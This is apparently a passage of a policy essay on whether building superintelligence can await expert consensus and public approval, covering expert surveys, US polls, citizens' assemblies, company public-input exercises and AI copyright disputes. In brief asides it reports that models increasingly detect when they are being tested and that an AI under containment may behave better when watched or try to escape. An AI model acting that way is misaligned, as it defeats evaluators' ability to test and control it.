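Meanwhile, companies have begun working towards gene-edited babies. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) describes two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Undark (2026) adds a third, Bootstrap Bio, and reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, now runs Origin Genomics in New York, which aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh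 the risks.

Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, welcomed new work at Columbia University on editing single letters of DNA in human embryos, but argued for a temporary moratorium on using edited embryos to make babies. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, asked for a moratorium of at least ten years and repeated the demand for consensus. They did not expect embryo editing to be medically necessary in that time, since parents at risk of passing on a disease usually have other options.

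In the United States, the main obstacle for these companies is an ordinary law. Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for heritable editing, as the Progress Educational Trust's *From nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* explains, and renews the ban in its yearly spending bills. A majority in Congress can therefore keep or end the ban without anyone establishing what society as a whole thinks.

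### What AI experts agree on

Experts have found it fairly easy to agree on general principles for AI. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar and adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One is that teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Demis Hassabis was among the signatories. The principles were worded so generally that competing developers could sign without changing their plans.

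Researchers have also agreed on what to study. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of about a hundred researchers, including people from American and Chinese institutions and several leading developers. It lists unsolved problems in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The number of problems listed suggests that the participants did not think developers could already control superintelligence.

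The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is the nearest thing AI has to an official scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. The contributors agreed that AI is already causing some kinds of harm, such as fraud and fake sexual images, but reported wide disagreement about whether people are likely to lose control of it. They also warned that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes test results harder to trust.

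In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk using the Delphi method, which is designed to bring experts closer together. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then change their answers. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the risks, assuming governments and companies took no further measures. Dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest, at 21.5%. Assuming practical safety measures, the average estimates still exceeded 10% for five risks and 5% for all 24.

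These figures are alarming, but "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy. Of two experts who both answered 20%, one might have been imagining a pandemic and the other an expensive cyberattack. An average can also hide wide disagreement, since the answers of a panel split evenly between 1% and 39% would average 20% too.

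Surveys of researchers show the same mix of shared concern and disagreement. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all seek power or resources because these help with almost any goal. A poll's result would therefore depend partly on whether it covered all AI researchers or only those who study safety.

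Experts who are concerned about risk don't necessarily support a precondition. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society for AI researchers, asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether research on human-level AI should stop until there was a way to control it fully. About 70% said no, according to its 2025 report.

### Agreeing that a system is safe

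The Statement asks for consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", which is much harder to reach than consensus that it is risky. Experts can agree that a risk exists even if one puts it at 2% and another at 60%, but to agree that a system is safe, nearly all of them must think the risk is very low.

Suppose a regulator required nine in ten experts to put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of that group would have to change their minds before the regulator could declare a consensus. Their answers were about advanced AI in general, and they might be less worried about a particular system once they had seen good evidence about it.

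In a workable test of expert consensus, experts would assess a named system under stated conditions of use, against a risk limit set before they saw the results. Whoever ran the test would also have to state who was on the panel and how it would answer objections, since a vote count can hide a real fault or a mistake the panelists share.

The scientists at Asilomar never met a standard like this. They agreed to continue research under precautions, and later found that most of it was harmless. Researchers could do something similar with AI by matching containment to a model's abilities and deferring the most dangerous experiments. But an AI model may behave better when it is being watched, and it may try to escape containment, while a weakened strain of *E. coli* can do neither. Evidence from contained experiments would therefore be less reassuring for AI, especially for a system more capable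 than its testers.

Many of the experts also work for developers. Their salaries and shares may depend on a model's release, and even without that, people who choose to build a technology tend to be optimistic about it. Some may be more worried than they can say in public. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. (Researchers at safety organisations have a bias too, since donors fund their work because they believe AI is dangerous.)

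Leaving out everyone with a conflict of interest would remove many of the people who know the newest systems best. At Asilomar, nearly all the scientists had a stake in the research, and the public trusted them partly because they were willing to delay their own work. Saeri and colleagues addressed this problem by collecting answers anonymously and keeping anyone with a competing interest out of the design and analysis. Anonymity lets employees give a frightening answer without their employer finding out, but it doesn't correct for optimism they sincerely hold.

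A panel could instead include developers' staff, give outsiders the same access to the model, and publish the two groups' answers separately. Suppose 57 of 60 employees and 20 of 40 outsiders judge a model safe. The combined result is 77%, enough to pass a two-thirds vote, even though the outsiders, who have nothing to gain from the release, are evenly split.

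## Public agreement: polls and citizens' assemblies

The Statement on Superintelligence also requires "strong public buy-in", but the signatories didn't say how to measure it. A government could commission an opinion poll, hold a referendum or convene a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot that studies a question before making recommendations. These methods could easily give different results, because a poll records what people already think, while an assembly gives a few of them several days to learn about the subject.

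### The poll published with the Statement

The Future of Life Institute released a poll by Bryson Gillette alongside the Statement. The pollster's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" would greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that people disagreed about whether to develop it. They also read that many researchers thought it could arrive within months or weeks of AI matching human experts.

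In all, 64% opposed developing it under current conditions: 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe and controllable. Hardin's announcement attributes the whole 64% to the second view, which makes the opposition sound more conditional than it was.

If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the whole 34% changed sides, adding them to the 16% who already supported development and the 16% whose answers the pollster classed as ambiguous would make 66%. The remaining 4% were presumably unsure. Support in the United States could then just about reach two-thirds, but only if the evidence persuaded nearly everyone who hadn't ruled out superintelligence.

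Hardin also reports that only 5% supported "the current status quo of unregulated development". According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), this 5% wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible". Another 11% wanted development to go through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Max Tegmark claims that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes the 11% and everyone who was unsure.

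Other answers suggest that many people had not settled on a policy. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, so at least 37% supported both. These were the two most popular policies among the people who knew least about current AI, yet 39% of that group supported unrestricted development. Some respondents may have misread the questions, since 23% called the possible extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI.

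Opposition rose with knowledge of AI, from 49% among people with the lowest scores on a knowledge test to 72% among those with the highest. But the test partly measured whether people believed that AI can already deceive humans or act to avoid being shut down, so those who were already worried had an advantage. By contrast, 46% of people who called themselves advanced or expert users of AI supported unrestricted development.

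### Wording, priorities and trade-offs

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls from 2026:

| Poll | What the pollster asked about | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | What companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
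| Quinnipiac, September | What companies should do "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | The development of AI | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | The advance of AI | 71% | 82% | 59% |

CBS and Quinnipiac interviewed people about a week apart, and both offered stopping as an option. Quinnipiac found 30% in favour of stopping, and CBS found 12%. Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to stop and a point at which companies could start again, while CBS asked only about speed. As with gene editing, each side could cite the poll it preferred. Opponents of stopping could point to the 44% who told CBS that companies should keep the current pace or go faster.

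None of these questions was about forbidding a release, and a person who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want the next model. Support for slowing down was lower in Anthropic (2026), which made people choose between remedies. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for the company and asked which three actions would best ensure that AI benefits humanity. Only 27% chose slowing development for safety, while 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. Anthropic has an interest in such results, though it also published the finding that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

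Many people also care more about other things. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, one of the sponsors of the state laws on frontier AI. Voters from both parties thought the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. But AI came last when they said which of 13 issues they cared about. Opinions on a subject that people rarely think about can change quickly, so a developer might get approval and then lose it after an accident. If the developer had already released the model's weights openly, it could not recall them.

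Pollsters met the same difficulties early on. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults. It found slightly less support for a pause than YouGov had, and thought its more neutral wording might be the reason. About 70% wanted an equivalent of the FDA for AI, although it estimated that 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. By late 2025, 64% of Anthropic's respondents were at least somewhat worried about AI taking jobs. The questions differed, so the two figures can't show how much worry has grown.

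Americans are also more wary of AI than people in many other countries. In 2024 the polling firm Ipsos found that 83% of respondents in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. The Chinese respondents were online and more urban and educated than the country as a whole. In a 2025 Pew survey, 50% of Americans but only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Neither firm asked about superintelligence, and people who like a translation app may still object to a system that could outmanoeuvre their government.

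The result of a worldwide poll would depend heavily on Asia, where most people live. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers people in 159 countries, all of them Claude users. Their answers can show what Anthropic's customers hope for and fear, but hardly anything about people who have decided not to use AI.

### What people expect AI to become

People can't give very meaningful approval to a technology if they expect it to be much weaker than its developers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public's expectations with those of Anthropic's staff. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

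The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but very different expectations for 2030. By then, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment.

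If the staff are right, many people who approve of AI today are approving of something milder than they will get. But the staff may well be too confident, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many of the staff write software, which AI does unusually well.

A pollster can reduce the problem by describing a particular system's abilities, as Bryson Gillette did. But in that poll, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, which is hard to reconcile with the 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Many people probably have no firm forecast and respond to whatever description they have just read. Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how the public would judge different proposals for regulating AI.

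### Four days in Lausanne

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time to study a question. The organisers choose members by lot and give them evidence from several sides. The members discuss the evidence in small groups, with facilitators who make sure everyone can speak, and then vote on recommendations. The Cambridge review board of 1976 did something similar, though the city didn't choose its members by lot.

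EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to give up two weekends. The organisers drew the 40 members from these volunteers.

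The volunteers were somewhat better educated than the other respondents, and fewer of them were on the political right. The organisers therefore weighted the draw to bring the final group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics. Only about one in forty of the people invited had volunteered, and they may have differed from the rest in ways that nobody measured and weighting couldn't correct.

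On the first weekend, the members heard from a professor at EPFL's AI centre, two members of the Swiss parliament and other speakers. They discussed what they had learned and held a preference vote on which issues mattered most, which left eight groups. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five and wrote proposals in small groups. The whole assembly then debated the wording and voted where members disagreed.

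The 20 resulting proposals include a federal office for AI, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. The members also wanted limits on AI systems that make decisions on their own. None of the proposals would require public agreement before a company released a model, although 63% of respondents in the earlier survey had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members may have thought that Switzerland could do little about this risk, or found jobs and fraud more pressing.

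By the end, members had on average become more favourable to AI. They may have found that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have picked up the outlook of EPFL, which develops AI. In one proposal, they called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, which suggests that the staff behaved fairly. The rating is weaker evidence that the speakers were balanced, because members could not easily know what a missing critic would have told them.

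EPFL published the results in February 2026. It intends to publicise them and look for ways to use them in future debates, but its report mentions no promise by the Swiss government to act on them or even reply.

### What other sponsors did with the answers

Taiwan's government moved much faster in 2024, when fraudsters were using AI to put celebrities' faces in online advertisements. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and chose about 450 of those who volunteered for an online assembly in March. They met by video in groups of about ten, using software to manage the discussion. Most wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability for fraud. Parliament passed a law with both measures that July.

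This is the clearest example of a government acting on an assembly about AI. But the question was narrow, almost everyone dislikes fraud, and the ministry that held the assembly could also draft the law. An assembly on whether to build superintelligence would have none of these advantages.

AI companies have mostly asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for Claude's "constitution", as Anthropic calls the list, and to vote on other people's. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and the organisers kept statements that had support across groups with different opinions. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution.

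Anthropic then trained a small experimental model on the public's principles. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it was less biased in some areas than a model trained on the company's own. The experiment had worked reasonably well, but Anthropic largely ignored it. The company added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to Claude's constitution in 2024. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, written by a small internal team with advice from the model itself and a few outside experts.

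In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to build ways of collecting public opinion. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world for their views on its rules for models, and changed some of the rules afterwards.

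Meta used deliberative polls, a method from Stanford University. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give the participants briefing materials, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. The difference between the two surveys shows how discussion has changed people's opinions. Participants don't have to agree on a joint recommendation. Meta held a poll on bullying in virtual reality in 2022, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and two on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants.

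In the 2023 poll, most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Meta said it would take the results into account in its policies. Landemore regards Meta's polls as one-off pilots and wants the company to turn them into a permanent institution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't ask the public whether to build or release a model, and all three seem very unlikely to ask if the public might say no.

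### A machine for finding agreement

Much of the cost of these exercises is paying people to run discussions and draft text. In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on an experiment with an AI system that does some of this work. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion can produce agreement.

About five people each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model uses these opinions to write several statements that the group might support. A second model predicts how each person would rank the statements, based on what that person wrote. The system then compares the statements two at a time in a simulated election, where the statement that more members are predicted to prefer wins each comparison. After the members read and criticise the winning statement,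 the language model writes new versions that respond to their criticisms, and the system ranks these in the same way.

More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The final statements also gave minority critics more weight than their share of the group. The researchers got similar results with 200 people chosen to mirror the British population.

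An eight-point increase is useful but far from consensus. The members never spoke to each other, and the system didn't check whether their opinions were factually correct. It also looks for wording that people can accept, and on a divisive question that wording may be as vague as the AI principles that rival developers signed at Asilomar.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, and some people now want to use them on a much larger scale. Landemore credits Michiel Bakker, one of the leaders of the DeepMind experiment, with suggesting in March 2026 that the best AI models could together draft a constitution for AI that most of humanity would accept. In August she proposed doing this in three stages:

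1. AI companies would use their own chatbots, which reach about a billion people each, to ask users what AI should do and never do. This could produce a draft within months.
2. People from around the world would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly would then approve, amend or replace the text.

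The first stage is quick but has serious weaknesses, most of which Landemore admits. People who don't use chatbots would be missing, and each company would control the software that summarised opinions about its own industry. Landemore also cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. A model with such values could misrepresent what users had told it. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, criticises a more extreme shortcut, in which an AI simulates citizens instead of consulting real ones. Simulated citizens may be useful for testing a questionnaire, but they can't consent to anything.

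### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Supporters of citizens' assemblies have wanted one for AI since at least 2023. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for involving randomly chosen citizens. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) complained that few members of the public had a voice at that year's AI summit in Paris.

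Landemore and Tang returned to the idea in September 2026 with *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Dario Amodei had just called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed, but neither the US nor the Chinese government wanted to slow down first. Landemore and Tang think the rivals would hold back if each were sure the others would too. This requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk limits themselves, so a competitor or a foreign government has little reason to trust the result.

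Landemore and Tang would involve a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. Its members would own no shares in a developer and would not be trying to win an arms race. They would still need evaluators, because people chosen by lot can't inspect a training run themselves. The members would judge the evaluators' findings, and perhaps how much risk the world should accept.

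The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign aimed at the United Nations, has a more modest plan. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The campaign wants the Dialogue to make room for the results of public discussions around the world. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, calls these openings "docking points", where officials could hear and consider what local assemblies had concluded. Davies also asks funders to pay for more assemblies.

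The first Global Dialogue took place in July 2026. According to Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign sent the UN its recommendations for the next dialogue that month and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and organisations in India, Uganda and elsewhere.

### Samples, agendas and authority

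A small assembly can misrepresent the public by chance. If the Swiss population were evenly divided on a proposal, a random group of 40 would give it at least 60% support about 13% of the time, but at least two-thirds support only about 2% of the time, so a higher threshold helps. Holding several assemblies on the same question and comparing their answers would also help. Landemore and Tang could reduce the problem by making their assembly larger, but the Citizens' Track can't do so by pooling community assemblies, because places with active campaigners would hold more of them.

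A global assembly would also have to reflect where people live. In a group of 100 that matched the world's population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Some members would return home to governments that punish dissent, and fear of punishment might affect their votes. American officials could easily dismiss a body in which their country had four votes.

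Control of the agenda is harder to correct, because whoever chooses the question and the speakers can influence the result without tampering with the vote. If developers and governments are kept out, as Landemore and Tang propose, the choice falls to the organisers and their donors, many of whom already want AI to slow down. It would be fairer to let supporters and opponents of a release each choose half of the speakers, and to let the members call others. The assembly would also need permission to reject the question, since an assembly that can only discuss how to deploy a model cannot recommend against deploying it. The Citizens' Track has an advantage here because local groups can choose their own subjects, but their answers may then be too different to combine.

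*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that an assembly can say in advance what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but is too slow to manage the emergency itself. A similar division of work seems sensible for releases, with members setting a limit on acceptable risk and experts deciding whether a model is within it. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that the slowness has some value, because it could delay decisions just long enough for people to consider safety.

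Most assemblies only give advice, and politicians often take just the parts they like. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In Ireland, by contrast, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution on abortion in 2017, and the government put the change to a referendum in 2018, which passed with 66% of the vote. The referendum also dealt with another weakness of assemblies, that only the members have heard the evidence. Everybody else could follow the campaign and decide for themselves whether to accept the assembly's advice.

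The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also criticizes researchers for paying too much attention to temporary groups chosen by lot and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people behave together. An assembly could at best help the public decide about a new model. If it approved the model after four days of study and most people outside it still objected, it would not have created strong public buy-in.

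Neither global plan gives anyone power over a company or a state. The docking points would at most oblige officials to listen, and the UN's Dialogue can't stop a training run. Landemore compares her proposed constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the Declaration, but breaking it hurts a government's reputation. She accepts that many governments break it daily. Reputational pressure works slowly, so it would come too late for a model that a company plans to release next month.

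Others have suggested ways to give citizens real authority. Landemore, writing for Democracy Without Borders, repeated a proposal she had made with the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace or supplement OpenAI's board with a global assembly. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes combining a global assembly with public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies, large enough to give the public a say in running them. Either proposal could make public agreement a precondition for one company's releases, but the company or its government would first have to hand over the power, and a rival that kept its own board could still release its systems without public agreement.

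A national legislature could require a referendum before any developer within its jurisdiction first releases a system above a certain level of risk, and ask a citizens' assembly to draft the question. Voters would then know what they were approving, and the result would bind the companies, though only in that country.

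## The permission of rights-holders

Each copyright owner has a separate legal right and can use it whatever the public thinks, whereas a referendum on an AI model would bind the voters who lost it. A novelist can refuse to let a company copy her books for training even if every other novelist has agreed. Her refusal covers only her own books, so the company can still train on everyone else's. She can also sell her permission, whereas nobody may pay a voter for a vote.

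Rights-holders' permission and public support also apply at different stages. Copyright matters mainly when a developer copies text, pictures or music to train a model, and again if the model's output reproduces a work. Public support is mostly about whether anyone should build or use the model at all.

### Ways of asking

Rules on permission differ mainly in how they treat an owner who does nothing. Under an opt-in rule, silence means no, so the developer has to find the owner and ask. Under an opt-out rule, silence means yes, and the owner has to object. A government can combine these rules with several kinds of licence:

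| Arrangement | Who agrees the terms | An owner who does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The developer and each owner | Stays out |
| Collective licence | The developer and a society acting for its members | Stays out, unless already a member |
| Extended collective licence | The developer and a society, whose licence the law extends to non-members | Is included and can claim payment |
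| Exception with opt-out | Nobody | Is included without payment |

A developer that wants to train on millions of books, photographs and songs can license big collections individually, since one contract with a picture library might cover a million photographs. Individual licences are much less practical for a million photographers with a few pictures each. With a collective licence, the developer instead signs one contract with a society that represents many rights-holders. The society collects the fee and divides it among its members, as similar societies already do for photocopying, but the developer still can't use work by non-members.

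Extended collective licences fill that gap. The society must represent a large share of the owners of a certain kind of work, and non-members can withdraw. Norway's National Library relies on one to put books online. If owners of 2% of the ten million works withdrew, the developer could use the other 9.8 million for a fee. But many owners would be accepting a price set by a society they had never joined. Spain's government proposed this system for AI training in late 2024 and dropped it in January 2025 after many artists protested.

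Under an opt-out exception, the developer's software checks for a machine-readable signal, usually a robots.txt file listing the parts of a website it should not collect. An illustrator can put this file on her own site but not on the many other sites that show her pictures. She may also opt out too late, because removing a work from a trained model generally means retraining the model, and nobody can remove it from copies of an open-weight model that other people already have.

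### Britain's opt-out proposal

In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception of this kind, which would let developers copy any work they could lawfully access, even for commercial training, unless the owner had opted out. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses to the consultation, which closed in February 2025. The government's plan was preferred by 3%, while 10% wanted to leave the law alone and 81% wanted it strengthened to require a licence in every case. That leaves at most 6% for the remaining option, a broad exception with no opt-out.

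These figures can't be read as a poll, because most responses came from the creative industries and many people sent in a template letter with few changes. But the plan had little support among developers either. Several large developers argued that if opting out were easy, so many owners would do it that the exception would be useless. Creators feared that opting out would be too hard, especially for individuals, and that licensed work would then be "competing with free". The government accepted that either could happen. If too many owners opted out, developers would still need licences for most valuable works. If opting out were too hard, the result would resemble the broad exception.

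The two sides also disagreed about what an opt-out should cover. Owners wanted it to apply to every copy of a work, wherever the copy appeared. OpenAI feared having to review its data again before each training run, and many developers wanted an opt-out to apply only at the place and time of collection. UK Music, which represents the music industry, rejected opt-outs altogether because "consent must be obtained, never assumed".

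While the consultation was open, in January 2025, the House of Lords amended the Data (Use and Access) Bill to make developers with links to Britain follow its copyright law wherever they trained their models. The filmmaker Beeban Kidron, an independent peer, had proposed the amendments, and the House of Commons removed them. Kidron then proposed requiring developers to disclose which works they had used. The Lords voted for versions of this four times, by 272 to 125 and 289 to 118 in May and by 242 to 116 and 221 to 116 in June, and the Commons refused each time. The exchange, which Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes as "ping pong", ended when the government promised two reports by March 2026.

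The peers concentrated on disclosure because British owners already have the right to refuse. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that copying protected works for commercial AI training in Britain requires a licence. But an owner who can't find out what a company has copied can't do much with that right.

The reports came out on 18 March 2026. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The government found "no consensus" on how to reconcile the interests of creators and developers, and decided to collect more evidence and leave the licensing market alone. Its economic assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), could only illustrate the likely costs and benefits of each option.

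Not much has happened since. Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*, petitioned Parliament for a legal duty to disclose training data, and in August the government offered to look at best practice instead. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister to ask who was now responsible for the subject. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she points out that the government has not yet said what regulation it intends. Lack of agreement has therefore kept the existing law in place, which in theory favours copyright owners. Meanwhile, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reports on a leaked Australian plan for an opt-out.

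The British rule has limited reach, because copyright law applies where the copying takes place. Large developers told the government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States.

### What American courts have decided

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied and the effect on its market. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative, is more likely to be fair use.

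Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the ruling as allowing companies to train on books they have bought. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors had not shown that its models damaged the market for their books, though he thought plaintiffs with better evidence would often win. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each decision depended on the facts before the court.

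Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, then settled for $1.5 billion. A new judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each. By April, people had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works, and the 350 valid opt-outs covered 1,802.

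The sum is well above the usual award of $750 a work but far below the legal maximum of $150,000, which would have come to about $72 billion in total. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts the payment at $3,127 for each claimed work after costs, which authors normally split equally with publishers whose contracts are still in force. Authors whose books had not been registered with the US Copyright Office in time got nothing. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out have sued separately, and several appeals against the settlement followed in August. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the case set no precedent because it ended in a deal.

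The first appeal court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then trained its search tool on text derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, calling the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

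Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the ruling as a warning to companies such as OpenAI. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, argues that the court was wrong to protect the headnotes at all. The ruling may not extend very far. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the hearing that Ross's tool didn't generate text, that the headnotes involved little creativity and that the two products competed directly.

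The next important decision may come from New York, where authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that training is fair use and calls these cases the most important chance yet to settle the question. The Copyright Alliance (2026) replies in a brief that developers can already buy licences, so owners lose a sale when developers copy without one. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected that kind of argument as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles them to one. In California, a judge has postponed the main hearing in the artists' case against Stability AI and Midjourney to September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, considered the general question still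 open on 5 November 2026.

### German and British judgments

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while compiling a list of nearly six billion images for AI training. Courts in Hamburg ruled for LAION, finding that the EU's 2019 exception for data mining can cover copies made to assemble such a dataset. The exception lets anyone with lawful access to a work analyse it unless the owner has opted out.

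In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought over song lyrics. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court took this as evidence that the model had memorised them. The court held that storing the lyrics in the model was itself copying, and that the data-mining exception didn't cover it. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment.

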